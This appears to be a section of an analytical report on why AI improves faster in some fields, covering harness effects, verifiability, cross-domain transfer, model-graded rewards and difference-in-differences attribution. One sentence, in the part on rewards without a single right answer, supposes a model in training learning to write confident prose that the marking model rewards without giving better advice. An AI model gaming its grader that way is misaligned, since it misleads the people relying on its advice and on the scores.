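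The harness may matter more in fields where agents are less mature. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On tasks that involved finding facts in long patient histories, one model scored 49% in one harness and 77% in another. That difference is 1.25 in log-odds, which is larger than the one-year gain on any of the finance or law benchmarks. In banking, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that a model followed conduct rules in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its work, but in 82.1% when it had to search for the rules.

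Wang and colleagues split each score into parts:

score = μ + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

Here μ is the average over all models and harnesses. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular pair does than its separate effects predict. An invented example shows why it matters:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 42% |
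| New model | 50% | 60% |

The score rises by 20 points if both the model and the harness change. The new model alone adds 10 points and the new harness alone adds 2, so 8 points come only from using them together. There is no single correct way to divide those 8 points. Splitting them equally gives the model 14 points and the harness 6.

In the medical study, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. This share depends on the models tested, because the harness would account for more of the variation among five models of similar ability. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across a broad set of benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

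### The verifiability hypothesis

If most of the progress comes from the models, we still need to explain why they improve faster in some fields. One popular explanation is verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably a computer can check an answer. Reinforcement learning needs a reward after each attempt. A program can test millions of pieces of code, but a lawyer might need an hour to judge one contract.

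The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed in July 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He listed five properties that help:

- people agree on what a good answer is
- checking takes seconds
- many answers can go through the check at once
- the result closely tracks real quality
- answers can be ranked, not just marked right or wrong

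Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument that November in *Verifiability*. He wrote that AI needs to be able to practise a task by starting again after each attempt, making many attempts and getting an automatic reward. He thought AI improves rapidly at such tasks, while creative and strategic work lags behind. Grace had suggested in 2013 that easily measured qualities may improve faster, though her reason was that measurements guide developers' efforts.

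Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he points out that it is hard for benchmarks without easy checks to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how fast AI improves at work that is hard to check. Automatic grading also makes popular benchmarks easier to train on than real work, as METR has warned.

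A better test would rate the verifiability of many kinds of work and compare it with rates of improvement. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, provide the ratings. They had language models score 17,951 O\*NET tasks on eight properties that make reinforcement learning feasible, including how easy the result is to verify and how easily a computer can simulate the setting. Each property gets 1 to 10 points, and the index is

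(average score − 1) / 9 × 100

Tasks that require a physical body score zero. Computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average score, 56.1, followed by office support at 53.2 and business and finance at 50.4. Among individual occupations, data entry keyers score 76.1 and tax preparers 70.9.

Nobody has compared this index with measured rates of improvement, and the available results are mixed. Software has a high index and fast benchmark gains, as the hypothesis predicts. Tax preparation also has a high index, but scores on TaxEval rose by only 0.2 in log-odds a year. TaxEval is saturated, so this isn't a clear counterexample. Mertens and colleagues found similar gains in most job families, which suggests that verifiability has little effect on how fast AI improves at short written answers. It could still matter for long tasks, in which an agent can test its work as it goes.

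### Whether training carries over to other fields

Verifiability would matter less if training on mathematics and code also made models better at law. Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of carry-over by training copies of the same model, each on 3,000 examples from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (predicting what a program does without running it). They then tested each copy on all six.

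Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from another domain. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the model trained on them directly. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training had already included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so any practice at reasoning helped it use this knowledge. Law might benefit in the same way because court decisions and statutes are public, but a model's training data is unlikely to include many confidential negotiations.

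Gains carried over less to harder tests, and training in one subject could lower scores in another. When the researchers trained a model mainly on hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Other experiments also found that carry-over depends on the pair of domains:

- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often reduced coding ability.
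- In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), nine of twelve pairs showed an improvement. Mathematics helped every other domain, but training on database queries made the model worse at mathematics.
- *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the model made little progress at the games themselves.
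- *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to use tools only on mathematics problems and then also did better in physics, business, philosophy and biology.

The last result is the most relevant to office work, because many occupations require using tools well. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) gives some evidence about when such skills carry over. Agents did better in unfamiliar domains if their training environments gave them a lot of information and required complex planning. Adding irrelevant details to those environments also helped, perhaps because the agents had to learn what to ignore.

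None of these experiments measured how much training on code improves legal work. Several also used models far smaller than the leading ones, so the amount of carry-over in commercial models remains unknown.

### Rewards without a single right answer

Developers can also make more work checkable. Wei notes that checking gets easier if someone prepares an answer key or a set of tests in advance. For a legal memo, experts could write a list of criteria, such as naming the relevant statute and identifying the client's main risk. Another language model could then mark the memo against each criterion. A memo that met seven out of ten would receive a reward of 0.7, so the model being trained would also learn from partial success.

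*CAPE* (2025) describes research in which different models largely agreed on whether answers in medicine, chemistry, economics and education were correct, as long as they had an expert's reference answer. As with exposure ratings, models can agree and still be wrong. A model in training might also learn to write in a way that the marking model marks highly, such as in confident prose, without giving better advice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that checkable rewards usually capture only a narrow part of quality, and that subjective tasks still need human feedback.

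When Cheng and colleagues collected data for reinforcement learning, they checked mathematics answers with fixed rules but needed a language model to mark open-ended science answers. About a third of the mathematics examples survived all the filtering, compared with less than 2% of the science examples. They filtered science more strictly because both the questions and the marking were less reliable. Reinforcement learning is therefore possible without fixed answers, but usable examples may be much harder to obtain.

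If these methods work well, AI progress in fields such as law should speed up once developers adopt them. If those fields continue to lag behind more verifiable ones, that would suggest that model-marked rewards are a poor substitute for real checks, or that something other than verifiability is slowing progress.

### Spending as a rival explanation

AI may also improve quickly at programming because programmers and their employers pay a lot for it, which gives AI developers good reason to buy programming data, hire programmers and build coding tools. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) treats computing power and better algorithms as helping all tasks alike, so differences between tasks come from how much data specific to each task is available. In that model, economic forces determine both the cost of the data and how much of it people produce.

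Claude and Gemini models have opposite strengths on coding and image benchmarks, which is weak evidence that companies direct their training toward particular skills, as Ho and colleagues note. Both benchmarks take little effort to score, so verifiability alone can't explain the difference.

Karpathy has since broadened his explanation. According to notes published by dsebastien, he said in a 2026 talk that capability depends on the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. The formula has no units, so it can't predict a rate, but it implies that a field can lag because it is low on any one of the four.

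The explanations are hard to separate because companies can spend money to make work easier to check. A company that expects large sales to law firms can pay lawyers to write thousands of marking guides. Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe the training environment for a task as a fixed cost, which is worth paying only if people do the task often enough. Researchers can't tell which factor matters more from fields that are both easy to check and profitable, so they need fields that have only one of these advantages.

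| | Customers pay a lot | Customers pay little |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Fixing software bugs | Logic puzzles |
| Hard to check | Legal strategy | Poetry |

AI should improve faster at logic puzzles than at legal strategy if verifiability matters most, and more slowly if spending does. METR found very fast progress in contest mathematics even though few customers pay for contest answers, which appears to support the verifiability explanation. But developers may still spend heavily on this field because they use contest results to advertise their models.

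A fairer comparison would stay within one profession. A computer can check whether the cases in a legal memo exist and whether the quotations are accurate, but it can't easily check whether advice to settle was wise. The same clients pay for both, so if AI improved much faster at citations, ease of checking would be the more likely reason. Researchers could also look for a field where someone invented an easier way to check the work while sales stayed the same, or one where sales jumped but checking got no easier.

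Adoption data can't show how much AI has improved in a sector, because adoption also depends on the cost of checking AI's work, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats as a separate barrier to automation.

### A difference-in-differences example

Economists often estimate the effect of a change by comparing a group it affected with one it didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose developers introduce a new way of training models on code. The rates below are invented and are in log-odds per year.

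| | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Law | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The estimated effect on coding is the excess over the change in law:

(1.3 − 0.5) − (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.7

The change in law represents everything else that happened in the same period, such as the arrival of larger models. The calculation assumes that without the new method, coding's rate would have risen by 0.1, as law's did. The two fields don't need to have started at the same rate.

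Data from earlier periods can make this assumption more or less believable. If coding's rate had already been rising by 0.3 more than law's in each period, the new method would probably account for only 0.4 of the 0.7. Even if the two rates had risen in parallel for a long time, the 0.7 would include the effect of anything else that raised coding's rate more than law's at the same time, such as the release of a much better coding harness.

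Carry-over causes a different problem, because law is then no longer unaffected. If the coding method raised law's rate by 0.1, nothing else changed, and the method raised coding's rate by the full 0.8. The estimate of 0.7 is too small because the calculation subtracts part of the method's own effect. In general,

estimate = effect on coding − effect on law

The next table gives four possibilities, all of which fit the measured rates.

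| Effect of the method on law | Change in both fields from other causes | Effect of the method on coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| +0.1 | None | 0.8 |
| +0.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.6 |

In the last row, training on code makes models worse at law, so the estimate is too large. Researchers can't tell from the scores which row is right. They would have to measure carry-over directly or choose a comparison field that receives less of it. Based on evidence from Cheng and colleagues, questions about tables might be a better choice than science. But fields that share little carry-over may also differ in other ways, which would make the parallel-trends assumption harder to defend.

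### Which sector gets the credit

If the second row of the table is right, AI in law now improves by 0.5 a year, of which 0.1 comes from training on code. A law firm measuring how fast its tools are improving should count the whole 0.5, but a funder judging whether its legal training data were worth the money should leave out the 0.1, because that gain would have happened without the data.

An analyst can credit an improvement to the field where people benefit or to the field where developers did the work. Both are reasonable, but mixing them counts the same gain twice. This would happen if an analyst credited software with all the benefits of code training, including those in law, and then credited law with its full improvement.

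A larger model or a more efficient training method may improve AI in nearly every sector. Dividing that gain between sectors by sales or hours would be an accounting choice, so reporting shared gains separately would be more informative. This matters even if the general factor behind models' scores has weakened, because a weaker factor can still account for much of the improvement.

### A study that could attribute gains

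A study of causes and sectors could combine these methods in six steps.

1. Ask people in each sector for about 450 new, unpublished tasks from their work, half of them easy to check automatically and half not.
2. Run an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness, at least twice each, with the same computing budget and no access to published answers.
3. Mix the unlabelled answers and have the same experts mark them all in one round.
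4. Train copies of one model on a single sector's tasks at a time, then test every copy on tasks from all the sectors that no copy has seen.
5. Collect figures on what developers spend on training for each field and what customers there pay.
6. Publish the predictions of the verifiability and spending explanations before running the tests.

The second step separates the model's effect from the harness's, and the fourth measures carry-over. The mix of tasks in the first step lets researchers compare checkable and uncheckable work for the same customers. Repeating the study each year would provide the earlier trends that a difference-in-differences analysis requires.

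The number of tasks comes from Liu and Han, who calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points between two harnesses 80% of the time. Comparing the gains of two sectors adds the uncertainty of both, so with this many tasks the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

The main obstacle is the time needed for marking. Running each of two models twice in each of two harnesses produces eight answers per task, or 3,600 per sector. Of these, 1,800 have no automatic check. If experts spent an hour on each, as graders did for GDPval, one sector would take about 1,800 hours, almost a year of full-time work. Marking would therefore take longest in the fields where progress is least well understood.

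Only developers could do the fourth step on their best models, and they may not want to reveal what they spend. Outside researchers could start with open models by adding legal tasks to the six domains that Cheng and colleagues used. Training one copy of an open model on code and testing it on law would give a first estimate of the carry-over that had to be assumed in the difference-in-differences example.
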